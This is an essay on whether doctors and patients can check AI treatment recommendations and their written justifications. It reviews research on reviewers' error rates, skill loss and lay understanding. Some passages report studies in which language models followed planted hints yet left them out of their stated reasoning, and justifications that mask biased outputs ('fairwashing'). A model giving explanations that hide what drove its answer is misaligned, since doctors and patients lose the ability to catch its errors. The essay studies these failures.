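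Careful Bob overrules 70% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. With a program that is wrong for 20 patients in 100, he corrects 14 errors and introduces 8. With a program that is wrong for 5 in 100, he corrects 3.5 and introduces 9.5, so errors rise from 5 to 11. He does more harm than good once the program is wrong for fewer than one patient in eight. His approval is still evidence that a recommendation is right, since about 98% of those he accepts from the second program are right, but he harms the patients whose right recommendations he rejects.

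In the trials with planted errors, the advice was wrong in half of the cases, and at that rate even a mediocre reviewer is useful. In a hospital with a good program, errors would be much rarer, and doctors might grow less alert to them. Epocrates describes a viewpoint article whose authors expect that AI alone will soon outperform doctors supervising AI at some tasks. Two of its four authors hold commercial positions in autonomous care, but the effect of the error rate on a reviewer's usefulness doesn't depend on their interests.

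The case against human review depends on what counts as an error. If Bob overrules the program so that Alice can see the birth, a trial that measured QALYs might count that as a mistake. The case is therefore much stronger for diagnoses and forecasts than for recommendations.

### Loss of skill

A good reviewer may get worse over time. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, and software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. The American College of Gastroenterology (2025) describes a study of four centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it for some examinations but not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

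The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before AI assistance became routine, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI afterwards. A fall of a fifth within months is alarming, and loss of skill is a plausible explanation. But the study was observational, and the patients or the working conditions may also have changed. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the earlier rate without it. Their skills could have declined so far that the software only partly made up for it, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

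Earlier trials had found that AI improves detection, but Yuichi Mori, the senior author, noted that they may have overstated the benefit. If the doctors in those trials had already lost some skill through using AI, their results without it would have been unusually poor.

Later evidence on how doctors' skills develop looked more reassuring, though it came from a single centre, which put the software in half of its examination rooms and followed its doctors for three years. The question remains open, and both sets of results concern spotting something on a screen. Weighing up a cancer treatment is a different skill. Doctors might lose it more slowly, or they might take longer to notice the loss because they seldom learn what would have happened with the other treatment.

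If skills do decline, the doctor's signature would lose value just as patients and hospitals came to rely on it more. Regular work without the program could slow the decline and would show how well the doctor currently performs alone. Hospitals could mix a few known errors into her practice cases, much as the researchers did in Pakistan, and count how many she catches. Without a measure like this, neither she nor her patients would know whether her review still adds anything.

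### What the sign-off is worth to Alice

Bob's approval of palliative care covers several claims, and Alice has more reason to trust it for some than for others. She can rely on him to notice if the program used the wrong cancer stage or left out her heart disease, because he has his own evidence about both. For these facts, his review can stand in for her understanding, just as it does when no AI is involved. His review is a better substitute if he formed a view before seeing the program's recommendation and had time to investigate any disagreement.

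Bob's approval adds much less on the question of how long Alice would live with each treatment. A well-written justification with a real citation could make him more confident without making him more accurate. If he is really relying on the program's record with patients like Alice, he serves her better by telling her so.

Alice can't learn from Bob's approval whether the extra months would be worth the discomfort unless he has asked her what she hopes to do with them. None of these experiments tested whether clinicians notice when a recommendation conflicts with a patient's values, since nearly all of them used diagnoses with a known right answer. A doctor who knew Alice well might notice such a conflict, but one who had only her record couldn't, so Bob has to include her when he reviews that part of the decision.

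## Whether it matters that the stated reasons are not the model's own

With Justifiable AI, Bob and Alice would check reasons that may have played no part in producing the recommendation. Supporters accept this because they think a good reason for a treatment is good wherever it comes from. Critics reply that reasons written to fit a recommendation can mislead people about the program that made it.

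### Hal's badminton and Dave's ethnicity

A model learns whatever patterns in past cases predict the correct answer. Muralidharan and Savulescu point out that these patterns often involve proxies, features that correlate with what matters but do not matter themselves. Hal's badminton is one such proxy. Muralidharan and colleagues suppose that the training data linked badminton with doing best on palliative care, perhaps because researchers gave too much weight to playing a favourite sport when they assessed quality of life. In their example, palliative care is better for Hal and would be even if he had never played badminton.

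Muralidharan and Savulescu's later example involves a more worrying proxy, ethnicity. Their patient, Dave, has late-stage cancer and a few months to live. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy might give him a few more years, but would probably cause mouth sores and loss of appetite. He comes from a culture in which food is central, and sees little point in living if he cannot enjoy it. His physician, Susan, favours chemotherapy. The program recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnicity, which in this example correlates with both his preferences and his risk of side effects.

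Susan typed Dave's background into his notes herself, but she did not think of it when she weighed the treatments. She rechecks her reasoning and finds nothing wrong, so, like Bob, she can't tell whether she or the program is mistaken. Learning that ethnicity influenced the output would not help her much, and it might lead Dave to refuse palliative care out of suspicion. A justification that mentioned food would show her what she had missed.

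The example makes a good case that a faithful explanation can be less useful than an unfaithful justification, but this is easier to accept because readers know from the start that palliative care is right for Dave. Susan and Dave do not know this. For them, ethnicity could be a proxy for a love of food, or it could reflect hospitals that offered chemotherapy less often to people like Dave. Dave can decide whether food matters that much to him. But if the same hospitals also gave those patients worse care, the program may underestimate how long he would live with chemotherapy, and he cannot correct that estimate by knowing how much he loves food.

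Some patients might feel alienated from a recommendation once they learn where it came from. Muralidharan and colleagues respond that two people can oppose slavery for different moral reasons, and each may think the other's reasons irrelevant, but neither gives up the cause because of it. They conclude that Hal would be irrational to reject palliative care because of the badminton, and that a doctor who leaves out such a distracting detail is not being paternalistic. The first conclusion seems right if Hal's own reasons are sound. The second assumes the doctor already knows the detail is irrelevant, and she may not know that about Dave's ethnicity.

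### Judges and their motives

Babic and colleagues compare reviewing a recommendation to hearing an appeal. In US federal courts, appeals judges usually accept the trial court's findings of fact and look for legal errors. They assess the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion, not what really moved her, even though she may be a former prosecutor who tends to favour the police. Several lines of legal reasoning can lead to the same ruling, and she may not know her own motives. Hatherley and colleagues similarly argue that people rely on experts' explanations even though these often don't match how the experts reached their judgments.

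The comparison supports the view that people can assess an argument without knowing what caused it. It is less helpful on whether they can rely on the facts in the argument. Appeals judges can reasonably defer to the trial judge on a witness's credibility because she heard the witness. The secondary model may have no comparable access to the evidence behind the recommendation. If it takes the figure of six extra months from published averages, Bob doesn't have the appeals judge's reason to defer.

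Babic and colleagues also allow that it would matter if the trial judge had taken a bribe, however good her written reasons were. This is probably because someone who has already decided the result will select facts and arguments to suit it. A secondary model that has to defend whatever the primary model recommends also starts from the result. In court, the losing side has a lawyer to point out what the judge omitted, but Alice would see only the case for palliative care unless the designers also had the secondary model argue for chemotherapy.

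### When the facts change

Hatherley and colleagues, who defend post-hoc explanations, mention a problem with insincere reasons. They imagine a manager who turns down an improvement to the company's technical systems. He says there is no money, but he is really worried about how the change would affect his own job. Lack of money is a good justification for refusing, but it is a poor guide to what he will do next, because he would still refuse if someone found the money.

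The same could happen to Hal. Suppose he chooses palliative care because of the mouth sores and loss of appetite, and a new drug then prevents both. If the first recommendation was based on badminton, the program may well recommend palliative care again when Bob reruns it, and the secondary model will write a new justification.

Muralidharan and Savulescu answer this kind of objection by arguing that what happens to a patient depends on the decision people make, so nobody needs to predict the program's output for its own sake. Hal and his doctor know why they chose palliative care, and they can reconsider when that reason no longer applies.

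This is convincing when they know the reason that matters. But suppose the program recommends palliative care for Alice mainly because of a blood test, and the laboratory later finds that it mixed up the samples. If the justification never mentioned the test, Bob has no particular reason to think that the correction affects his advice. He could protect her by running the program again after every change to her record, but the justification still would not have told him that the blood test was the entry most worth double-checking, as a faithful explanation might have.

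### Fair-sounding reasons that hide bias

Reasons that are acceptable in each individual case can still conceal unfair treatment across many cases. Muralidharan and Savulescu illustrate this with Sam, a black man with a credit score of 680 who applies for a bank loan. The primary model recommends refusal, and the secondary model gives as reasons that his score is below 720 and his income falls in a certain bracket. This standard would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, but the program typically turns down similar white applicants only when their scores are below 660. Because a threshold of 660 would also be reasonable, a banker who reviews applications one at a time and does not remember the reasons given for the others would see nothing wrong.

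Aïvodji and colleagues called this sort of danger "fairwashing" in 2019, and it could arise in medicine too. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a program recommends palliative care to 60 of 100 black patients and 40 of 100 white patients with the same cancer, fitness and wishes. Every justification mentions the side effects of treatment and the modest gain in survival. Each doctor could find the justifications she reads convincing, and only someone who compared the 200 records would notice the racial difference.

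Muralidharan and Savulescu agree that the bank's practice is unjust. As a remedy, they propose regular audits, in which people check whether similar cases receive consistent justifications and examine the training data and how developers tested the program. They argue that even a transparent model would need audits. In an unjust society, race can help predict who will repay a loan even after a model accounts for income and education, so a model that estimates repayment accurately may use race or a proxy for it. On their view, finding race in the model does not prove that the procedure is unfair, though the outcome may still be unjust.

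They go further and argue that an unfair program need not make the bank's procedure unfair. Suppose the banker's stated rule is to refuse anyone with a score below 700, but the program secretly uses 710 for Indian applicants. If no Indian applicant scores between 700 and 710, the banker makes the same decisions as she would with a fair program. If one scores 705, she can see that the refusal breaks her rule and overrule the program.

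The banker can notice this because she has a single number to compare with a known threshold. Doctors seldom have such a rule for choosing between chemotherapy and palliative care. Patients like Hal and Sal should get different advice despite having the same prognosis, so a difference in advice is not in itself a sign of bias. Auditors would need to look at many patients and know both how ill each one was and what each one wanted. A patient like Dave could not do this himself.

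Audits are therefore a good answer to the objection, but the justifications contribute little to them. Auditors can compare recommendations across groups whether or not the program gives reasons. Once they find a difference, they may also need to know what the model relied on. Muralidharan and Savulescu discuss a real program that allocated healthcare resources according to patients' expected medical spending. Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same expected spending, so the program underestimated their needs. Muralidharan and Savulescu rightly stress that knowing how the program calculated spending did not settle whether need was the right standard. But the researchers knew what to compare with patients' health because they knew the program used spending. A plausible medical reason for each allocation would have made the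 problem harder to find.

### Being right by luck

Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that doctors who rely on an opaque system can lack knowledge even when their belief is true and justified. Their argument uses what philosophers call the safety condition, which says that a person knows something only if she could not easily have been wrong about it. Someone who looks at a stopped clock at the one moment it shows the right time has a true belief, but would have been wrong a minute later. A doctor who trusts the Mount Sinai model may be in a similar position. The model may correctly rate a patient as high-risk because it detects which X-ray machine was used, and it would have been wrong if staff had used a different one.

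Muralidharan and Savulescu reply that a faithful explanation would not give the doctor knowledge either. They think that even if she learns which proxies the model used, she still needs a justification to find out whether those proxies correlate with anything that matters.

Who is right depends on what the patient's belief is based on. Hal believes that palliative care suits him because he loves food and chemotherapy would spoil it. He and his doctor can confirm both points without the program, so he would still have good reason for his belief if the badminton turned out to be a fluke. Alice's belief that chemotherapy would give her six months is based on a figure that neither she nor Bob can confirm for her case. If that figure is right only by chance, a well-written argument around it does not make her belief any safer. She may still act on it, since patients often have to act on probabilities,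 but Bob has good reason to find out where the figure came from.

Baum, Mantel and colleagues proposed a different kind of secondary model in *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence* (2022), two years before *AI and the need for justification* appeared. They argue that somebody must be responsible for a decision made with AI, and that a person can be responsible only if she has an explanation of the system's recommendation. They think explanations in terms of reasons suit this purpose best, particularly when she disagrees with the recommendation. Their secondary model would output the reasons a person would have had if she had made the recommendation on the same basis as the primary model. The doctor could then judge whether those reasons were good.

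A system that reports the model's own reasons would have to report to Susan that Dave's ethnicity counted, while Justifiable AI could cite the food directly. Muralidharan and Savulescu think Baum and colleagues' proposal would often supply the wrong reasons, because even accurate models rarely work directly from what makes a treatment right. They also argue that Susan can take responsibility for her decision if she has reasons she can assess for herself.

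Baum and colleagues' proposal would be more useful when the disagreement is about a forecast. If Alice's program recommends palliative care because it predicts severe discomfort from chemotherapy, Bob needs to know about that prediction, and he would not learn of it from some other good argument for palliative care.

### An argument for either treatment

Suppose the secondary model can write an equally convincing case for chemotherapy and for palliative care. Its case for palliative care is then no evidence that palliative care is medically right. Let E stand for the justification surviving Bob's check, and let "right" mean right about a medical question, such as which treatment would keep Alice alive longer. Then

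odds of being right, given E = odds before × P(E | right) / P(E | wrong).

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. It compares how often justifications survive when the recommendation is right with how often they survive when it is wrong. If the two rates are equal, the ratio is one and the odds don't change.

The table uses made-up figures for a program that is right for 80 of 100 patients. One secondary model produces equally good arguments for any recommendation, while the other's arguments contain more visible mistakes when the recommendation is wrong.

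| Secondary model | Right recommendations that survive | Wrong recommendations that survive | Likelihood ratio | Share of survivors that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues equally well for anything | 76 of 80 (95%) | 19 of 20 (95%) | 1 | 76/95 = 80% |
| Makes more visible mistakes when the recommendation is wrong | 72 of 80 (90%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 2 | 72/81 ≈ 89% |

With the first model, Bob may feel more confident after reading the justification, but the recommendation is no more likely to be right.

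Muralidharan and Savulescu expect something closer to the second model. They argue that any defence of a wrong recommendation must contain a mistake of fact or reasoning, and they cite research in which language models made more things up when they had to defend falsehoods. But a mistake lowers the survival rate only if Bob notices it. An argument can also mislead by leaving something out, even if every sentence in it is true.

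They also discuss two programs that disagree. Program A is right 99% of the time and gives no reasons, while program B is right 80% of the time and gives reasons. They deny that a doctor should always follow A, because B's reasons might reveal something that shows A is wrong in this case. If there are only two treatments and the programs make their mistakes independently, A is right and B wrong in 0.99 × 0.20 = 19.8% of cases, and B is right and A wrong in 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.8%. When they disagree, the odds are therefore about 25 to 1 in favour of A. For B to be the better choice, its reasons must be more than 25 times as likely to survive checking when B is right as when it is wrong. A dangerous allergy in the patient's record that A's treatment would trigger could meet that standard, but a fluent summary of the research almost certainly could not.

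Hospitals could measure the ratio before using a secondary model. They would take past cases where the right answer is now known, have the secondary model argue for both the right and the wrong option, and count how often doctors accepted each argument. The ratio could be close to one, meaning that doctors accept both about equally often, since radiologists who read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning rejected no more of its wrong diagnoses than those who read almost no reasoning.

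Even a secondary model with a ratio of one could help Alice with her part of the decision. Its case for chemotherapy might assume that she would accept a lot of discomfort to live until the birth, while its case for palliative care might assume that she would not. She knows which assumption is true of her, so it doesn't matter that the model could write both cases equally well.

### What tests of language models have found

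One language model now often gives both the recommendation and the reasons for it. It writes out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then gives an answer. Because the reasoning comes first, a doctor may assume that it led to the answer. Researchers can test this without examining the model's internal workings, by changing the question or the reasoning and seeing what happens to the answer.

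*Walk the Talk?* (2025) used 30 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions, to compare how much each piece of information affected a model's answers with how much the model's explanations implied that it did. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, but with so few questions the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.77. On one question the study examined closely, GPT-4o scored 0.13 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.27, which means Claude's explanations tended to stress the information that affected its answers less.

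*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three later models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 MedQA questions. The models answered between 86% and 92% correctly. The researchers then blanked out, one at a time, the parts of each question that the stated reasoning relied on. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. The models may still have used the parts whose deletion changed nothing. If a fever and a blood test both point to an infection, removing either one may leave the answer the same, even if the model used both.

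Their test with hints is harder to dismiss. They added a line to each question stating which option was correct. In the version where the line was wrong, ChatGPT chose the option it named in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. A model trained to follow instructions may reasonably give some weight to such a line, but a doctor who read only the explanation would usually not learn that the line had decided the answer.

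Not every suspected influence had an effect. Earlier work had found that models could learn to keep choosing one option, such as B, from examples in which B was always correct. Afolabi and colleagues tested this and found almost no effect.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests on medical questions, reported in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*. They gave 14 models questions from four medical collections and changed clinical details. When they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer.

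For the 11 models whose reasoning they could examine, Xu and colleagues checked whether the reasoning mentioned the new detail and whether the answer changed. Neither happened in 72.9% of cases. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the altered questions and agreed that the original answer was still defensible, or at least arguable, in 98.5% of them, so an unchanged answer was usually acceptable. But the reasoning mentioned the new detail in only 10.5% of all cases. That leaves about 17% in which the answer changed and the reasoning did not mention the new detail. These cases are the most troubling because a reader of the reasoning would not have known that something had affected the answer.

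Xu and colleagues also damaged the reasoning itself, for example by cutting it short or deleting a step, and had the models continue from there. Accuracy changed by at most 1.6 percentage points for 11 of the 14 models. Nine models also answered without writing any reasoning, and the typical one did about as well that way.

These results may not apply to the best current models. Most of the models Xu and colleagues tested were small, and for the three commercial ones they could examine only the answers. Both studies used multiple-choice exam questions, which a model may be able to answer from memory. A model that has to work out a treatment plan from a long patient record may depend more on the steps it writes down. Still, the results are good reason not to treat written reasoning as an account of how a model reached its answer unless someone has tested that model on that kind of task.

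Xu and colleagues call reasoning "decorative" if it does not drive the answer. They point out that such reasoning can still help a reader check the answer, which is close to what supporters of Justifiable AI believe. But the reasoning in the mountain sickness example would also fail as a justification, because it describes the wrong illness. Bob could catch a mistake like that by comparing the text with Alice's record. He would find it much harder to notice that a detail had changed the answer if the text didn't mention that detail.

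Some of those hidden influences may be harmful. The two clinicians agreed that 10 of the 75 changed answers they reviewed were clinically harmful. In one, the model's rating of a patient with signs resembling sepsis changed from urgent to non-urgent after the researchers changed the patient's age or sex. Hospitals could check for bias the same way, by running a case twice with one such detail changed. This would be quicker than waiting for a pattern to appear among hundreds of real patients.

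The hint experiment is another reason for Bob to keep his own view from the program. If Alice's record includes a note that he favours chemotherapy, a language model may recommend chemotherapy because of the note but cite only the stage of her cancer and her wish to see the birth.

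## Whether patients can tell a sound justification from a bad one

If doctors often miss errors in a program's advice, nobody can reasonably expect Alice to catch them. Supporters of justification leave Bob to check the medical claims and ask Alice only to judge whether the trade-off is right for her.

This division of labour works only if Alice understands the claims well enough to apply her values to them. If "moderate discomfort" means spending most of the day in bed and she pictures an upset stomach, she will weigh the wrong outcome. Her judgment also must not depend too much on the wording of the facts.

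### How wording changes a choice

In 1982, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked patients, doctors and business students to imagine they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiotherapy. Some read that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the operation and 34 are alive after five years, while of 100 who have radiotherapy, all survive the treatment and 22 are alive after five years. Others read the same figures as deaths, with 10 people in 100 dying during or soon after surgery and none during radiotherapy. Only 18% of those who read about survival chose radiotherapy, compared with 44% of those who read about deaths, and the wording affected doctors as much as patients.

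Both versions were accurate, so Bob could check every figure in a justification and still approve wording that sways Alice's decision. The participants were only imagining the choice, and real patients with time to think may be less swayed by wording. But the result makes it hard to believe that people simply look up their values and compare them with the facts.

Alice is better protected than most patients against slanted wording because she has a definite goal. Whether she reads "six more months" or "only six more months", she can compare the figure with the date of the birth. Hal has no such date and has to weigh six months of nausea and tiredness against a few more comfortable weeks, so the wording could matter more to him. Stating each outcome both ways, as the number of patients who live and the number who die, would at least make the slant easier to notice.

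### Whether lay readers notice poor medical advice

Patients also judge for themselves whether a medical text is believable, and many now consult chatbots without a doctor. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested how well they judge what they read in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), later published in NEJM AI. The researchers took 150 questions from an online forum where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3, an early language model, also answer them. Four physicians rated GPT-3's answers, and the researchers sorted these into high and low accuracy.

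In one experiment, 96 people each read ten questions and their answers without knowing who had written the answers. They judged 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers to be valid, 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers, and 81% of the doctors' answers. They were also about as willing to follow the low-accuracy AI answers (3.85 on a five-point scale) as the high-accuracy ones (4.00).

People are probably less gullible than these figures suggest. An answer could count as low-accuracy if most of the physicians had rated it "maybe", so some of these answers were doubtful rather than wrong. The doctors' answers were hurried forum posts, some full of typing errors, which may explain why readers liked them least.

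Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, found that people were much more likely to accept accurate chatbot replies than inaccurate ones. They showed 115 people 15 replies about five common health problems, and five of the replies were inaccurate. On average, about 23% of participants accepted an inaccurate reply and 75% accepted an accurate one. The share who rejected an inaccurate reply ranged from 41.7%, for chest pain and for headache with disturbed vision, to 76.5% for heartburn.

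We can roughly compare the two studies by their likelihood ratios, which here measure how often people accept sound advice relative to unsound advice. The last column shows how much we could learn from a patient's acceptance about a program that is right for 80 of 100 patients.

| What people read | Sound advice accepted | Unsound advice accepted | Likelihood ratio | Share of accepted advice that is sound |
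|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's answers to forum questions | 95% | 87% | 1.1 | 81% |
| Chatbot replies on five common problems | 75% | 23% | 3.3 | 93% |

The most likely reason for the gap is that the studies used different kinds of error. Denecke and Gabarron had an AI tool write deliberately inaccurate replies about problems most people know something about, and they classified the replies themselves, without a clinician. GPT-3's errors were genuine mistakes. A mistake in a justification for cancer treatment would probably be genuine too, and it would concern something Alice had never had reason to learn about. Denecke and Gabarron also showed the replies in a fixed order, so participants may have grown more suspicious as they went along.

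Denecke and Gabarron's other results suggest that an easy remedy is unlikely. People who felt confident in their ability to understand health information did not clearly differ from others in how much they trusted the replies. A tentative tone made little difference, and disclaimers did not consistently make people more inclined to seek a second opinion.

### Reasons for any answer

Neither study separated the advice from the reasons for it. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a justification. In this study, 81 lay people read descriptions of symptoms and chose one of three diagnoses. An AI voice then recommended a diagnosis and justified it in two or three sentences that connected it to the symptoms. The researchers had written such a justification for every option. The experimental design determined whether the voice agreed with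 a participant, regardless of which diagnosis was right.

Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of the trials in which the voice contradicted them. They became more confident when it agreed, although in those trials it would have agreed with any diagnosis they chose. Whether the voice sounded human or mechanical made no difference.

So a secondary model that can argue for anything might change the minds of many lay people. The participants may still have been sensible, since all three diagnoses were plausible and someone with no medical training can reasonably defer to a system she assumes knows more. The study also had no group that heard a recommendation without reasons, so the reasons may have had little effect. Most of the participants came from the researchers' own networks, and they had nothing at stake.

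*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared AI advice with and without written explanations. The explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants rejected wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The radiologists who read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning showed much the same pattern. If reasons rarely help trained people reject bad medical advice, Alice should not have to rely on them to do so.

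### Members of the public with a chatbot

The largest experiment with lay people tested conversations with language models rather than finished texts. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, often an internet search.

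When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right action no more often than the control group, and named relevant conditions less often.

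Part of the trouble was that people left out important information. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, users began by giving only some of the important symptoms, and they added more later in fewer than half of these. A patient could leave out her priorities in the same way, as Alice would if nobody asked what she was hoping to live for. A doctor who interviews her well can prevent this, and a chatbot might too if it asks better questions than chatbots did in 2024.

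Participants were also poor at choosing among the models' suggestions. About 34% of the conditions the models mentioned were correct, compared with about 39% of those in participants' final answers, so participants did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. This suggests a problem with the proposal to give Alice several justifications. She could choose among them by her values, but she would probably be bad at telling which was medically soundest.

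The models are now old, and current ones would do better on their own. But the old models already named a relevant condition in nearly every case, so lack of medical knowledge was not the main obstacle. Bean and colleagues doubt that better test scores will automatically lead to better results with real users.

### Feeling that one understands

A patient might say that the justification makes perfect sense to her. Whether this should be reassuring depends on how well people can judge their own understanding.

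Gong, Tang and Peng (2024), in *The effect of subjective understanding on patients’ trust in AI*, measured how well people felt they understood hospital pharmacies where AI robots mix the drugs for infusions, and tested what they actually knew. In one of their studies, 130 people imagined needing an infusion for an infected wound and read that either pharmacists or robots would prepare it. On a seven-point scale, they rated their understanding of the process at an average of 5.24 for pharmacists and 4.41 for robots. They then answered three questions about it, each with three options, and got an average of 1.14 right for pharmacists and 0.95 for robots. Guessing would have given them an average of 1, so they knew almost nothing about either process, even though they felt they understood the pharmacists’ better.

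Trying to explain something can weaken people's sense that they understand it. In another study, participants' ratings of their own understanding fell from 5.65 to 4.51 after they described in detail how pharmacists prepare an infusion. Their ratings for robots started low and hardly changed.

The last study bears most directly on consent. People who read a consent form about the robots rated their understanding at 5.19, against 3.72 for those who did not, and higher ratings went with greater trust. Gong and colleagues did not test whether the form had taught people anything. They still recommend such forms to build trust, and suggest that hospitals could simply assure patients that an explanation is available, because this alone may make them feel that they understand. That would be a poor use of consent, because a patient who wrongly believes she understands has less reason to ask questions,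 and the hospital would have encouraged her mistake.

Much other research has the same gap because it relies on people's ratings of their own understanding, which can't show whether they learned anything true. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists many studies that measured understanding by asking people whether they understood. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that AI-written explanations of charts about AI models made 128 people feel they understood more and raised their trust. The increase in felt understanding was about the same for people with a master's degree or higher as for the others.

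Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested when felt understanding is a good guide. They gave 200 people an artificial task in which prior knowledge was useless. Participants saw a line graph with one stretch highlighted as the basis for an AI's decision, and predicted whether the AI would label the graph A or B. They practised on 20 graphs, learning the AI's answer each time, and then predicted its answers for 20 more. The highlighting was fully correct for some participants, while for others it overlapped with the true stretch by only 85%, 70% or 55%.

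Even with fully correct highlighting, only some participants predicted the AI's decisions much better than chance. Predictions were worse when the highlighting had only a 70% or 55% overlap with the correct version. People's ratings of their own understanding matched their scores only when the highlighting was fully correct. If the same holds for medical texts, a patient's sense that she understands is least reliable when the text is flawed, and she cannot use that sense to tell whether it is. However, the finding about self-ratings came from an exploratory analysis, and participants were predicting a model's decisions, not deciding whether a treatment suits someone.

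AI can also improve real understanding. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, concludes that the evidence leans towards AI making communication easier for patients to understand, as long as the information is accurate. Someone other than the patient has to check its accuracy.

### What decision aids show

Patient decision aids are the closest thing to a reviewed justification that researchers have tested on a large scale. These leaflets, videos or websites set out the benefits and harms of each option and help patients work out which outcomes matter most to them. A 2024 Cochrane review, a standard summary of medical evidence, by Dawn Stacey and colleagues covered 209 trials with more than 100,000 participants. Compared with usual care, decision aids raised knowledge test scores by about 12 points out of 100. Patients who used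 them were also about 75% more likely to make an informed choice that fitted their values, although the reviewers were less certain of this result.

This is good evidence for the justification view's central claim. Ordinary patients can learn the relevant facts and use them to choose in line with their priorities, and they do so more often when someone gives them suitable material. The gain in knowledge has also been tested, unlike the effect of Gong and colleagues' consent form.

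The decision aid trials are much weaker evidence that patients could cope with the output of a secondary model. Experts usually write and check a decision aid before any patient sees it, so these trials did not test whether patients could catch mistakes. A decision aid also presents every main option, whereas the justification in Alice's case defended only one. The secondary model would also write a new text for each patient, which nobody could check in advance. A hospital could keep more of the proven benefit of decision aids by having the secondary model take its medical facts from a tested aid, just as the model could take forecasts from a tested survival model.

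### What heart patients wanted

Maris, Koçar and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death*, asked patients how they would like to share this work with their doctors. They interviewed 24 people in the Netherlands and Germany whose heart conditions put them at risk of sudden death. Eleven had an implanted defibrillator, a device that shocks the heart when its rhythm becomes dangerous. The interviewers described four situations in which AI played a growing part in deciding who should get one.

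In the last situation the patient faced the AI without a doctor, and every participant found this unacceptable. They thought doctors should judge whether the AI was reliable and should mostly be able to explain it, but that this was too much to expect of patients. One man compared it to his blood tests, where he could see that a value was low but couldn't say what that meant. Participants did want to know the AI's track record and how many patients had come before them.

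They also wanted the doctor to be a sparring partner on the question of values, helping them work out whether a treatment fitted their lives. This gives the doctor a more demanding role than Justifiable AI does, and it is probably more realistic.

One woman had to choose between a defibrillator and medication that left her too tired to function in her family. She found it hard to grasp what her decision would mean, and thought that a computer showing the defibrillator to be the best solution would have spared her the doubt, though she still wanted a say. But she could learn from data only how each option would affect her risk and her energy. It was up to her to decide how much risk from an operation her family life was worth. A patient who is tired of doubting may hand over that decision along with the medical ones, and a confident justification would make this easier.

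The participants volunteered through heart associations, so they may be more engaged than most patients. The interviews also show what people want from doctors, not how well they would judge a justification.

### Who is likely to struggle most

According to a policy brief that Ankolekar cites, between 22% and 58% of people in the EU report difficulty finding, understanding, judging or using health information. Older, poorer and rural people have more difficulty. Education helps only partly, since many highly educated people struggle with medical statistics. Ankolekar adds that too much technical detail can overload patients and lead them to defer to the doctor, so a longer, more complete justification could be harder for Alice to check.

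The experiments probably show lay people at their best. Most participants were only imagining an illness, with no pain and nothing to lose. Gong and colleagues' samples were mostly young adults. Bean and colleagues accepted only English speakers and note that their scenarios left out the urgency and stress of real symptoms. Alice is dying, may be in pain or on drugs that make it hard to concentrate, and has to decide soon. Fear could make her skip the sentence about side effects, or stop reading after the word "palliative". A patient who reads in a second language might understand every medical term and still miss that the "only" in "only six months" expresses a judgment.

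These people might lose most from a system that relies on patients to do the checking. Maris and colleagues warn that expecting patients to take a more active part may widen existing health inequalities. Interpreters, a relative at the appointment and a second conversation the next day could all help, but they take time that clinics often lack.

Ankolekar suggests judging an explanation by whether patients can afterwards answer questions about what the system recommends, how confident it is, where it is weak, and what the alternatives are. Bob could ask Alice to say in her own words what she expects from palliative care and what she would be giving up. If she says she is choosing it so that she can be there for the birth, he knows they need to talk again, even if she found the justification clear.

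## When the more accurate option cannot be justified: leaving the choice to the patient

Alice may fully understand a justification and still find that it doesn't support the program's advice. If the program has a better record than her doctor, but neither she nor the doctor can find a good reason for its advice, they have to decide how much weight to give the record on its own.

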